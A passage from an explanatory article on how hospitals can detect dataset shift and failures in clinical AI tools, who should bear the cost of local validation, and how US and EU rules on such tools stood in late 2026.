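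Other tests check for dataset shift in the patients or their records. They don't require outcomes, so they can start on the first day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares one input, such as age, between two periods. It finds the largest difference between the periods in the share of patients below any given age. With 1,000 patients in each period, a difference of about six percentage points is statistically significant. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough. A change that small would rarely affect care, so a large health system will detect many harmless shifts.

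These tests also can't detect concept shift if the patients' ages and blood results look the same as before. Detecting that shift requires data on patients' outcomes. The paper by Dolin and colleagues proposes their approach but doesn't test it in a working hospital.

A small hospital can learn a lot just by counting alerts. Suppose a tool normally flags 15% of 600 patients a month, or 90. With chance variation alone, the monthly count would usually fall between about 73 and 107. A 43% rise, like the one in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, would bring it to 129 and stand out within a month. Staff couldn't tell from the count whether the extra alerts were right, but they would know when to investigate. Counting alerts would also have exposed the kidney model that flagged every image after a change of file format.

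### Who should do the testing

Researchers disagree about how much of this work each hospital should do. Van Calster and colleagues want a local study before each adoption, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* also warns that one good outside test doesn't guarantee that a tool will work. On this view, a hospital that relies on someone else's test is experimenting on its patients without recording the results. Epic's sepsis models support the argument. The second model needed different thresholds in Michigan and Georgia, and test results for the first varied widely between hospitals.

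The main objections to requiring every site to test tools locally are cost and delay. A rural clinic may have no statistician, no usable archive and too few cases to get a clear answer. PACS-AI is free, but each hospital that uses it has to connect it to its own image archive and network, and needs graphics processors with at least 48 GB of memory. Four of the six hospitals that installed it, all in Canadian cities, still use it mainly on old images. If the law required every site to complete its own validation, useful tools might reach only rich hospitals. Patients elsewhere would go without, even if the tool was better than the care they were getting.

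Critics of the local duty prefer either shared testing, in which hospitals pool their results, or a legal duty on the vendor, which makes money from every site and can spread the cost. Ten hospitals with 30 cases a month each have 300 in total, enough to detect a ten-point fall in less than three weeks. But pooling can hide a failure at one site. If nine hospitals of equal size have a sensitivity of 62% and the tenth has 30%, the average is 58.8%, which looks normal.

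Chen and colleagues don't want poorer regions to wait for perfect models, but they think local validation should be mandatory. They also want it to test tools against an objective standard of care, because a tool that only matches overworked and poorly equipped doctors may still not be safe enough.

Separating the tasks resolves much of the disagreement. A vendor or a group of hospitals pooling their data can test whether a model recognises a disease at all better than a small clinic can. Only the clinic can find out whether its software sends the right data and how many alerts its staff will get, but it can do so cheaply by running the tool in silent mode for a few weeks. Accuracy on the clinic's own patients is harder to establish. A small clinic can't measure it precisely, so the vendor should at least have to tell the clinic how similar the pooled hospitals are to it.

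### The rules in late 2026

US law doesn't require most of these checks. Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668 came through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The older product may have had little clinical testing. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to products that didn't use AI. Only three of the 691 went through premarket approval, the strictest route. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but doesn't require them.

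By January 2026, the FDA had signalled that it would loosen its oversight of certain kinds of decision-support software. According to Handler, this shifts more responsibility to developers and health systems.

HTI-1, a regulation that the US health department finalised in December 2023, required vendors of certified health record systems to tell users how the predictive tools they supply were developed and tested. This information could help a hospital see, before buying a tool, that it was trained on labels such as billing codes. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements.

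The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) explains that the Act sets duties for high-risk systems on risk management, testing, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Developers must also examine their assumptions about what their data measure. A developer that used spending to represent illness, as Optum did, would have to address that choice. The US standards agency NIST gives similar advice, but following it is voluntary.

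The European duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026).
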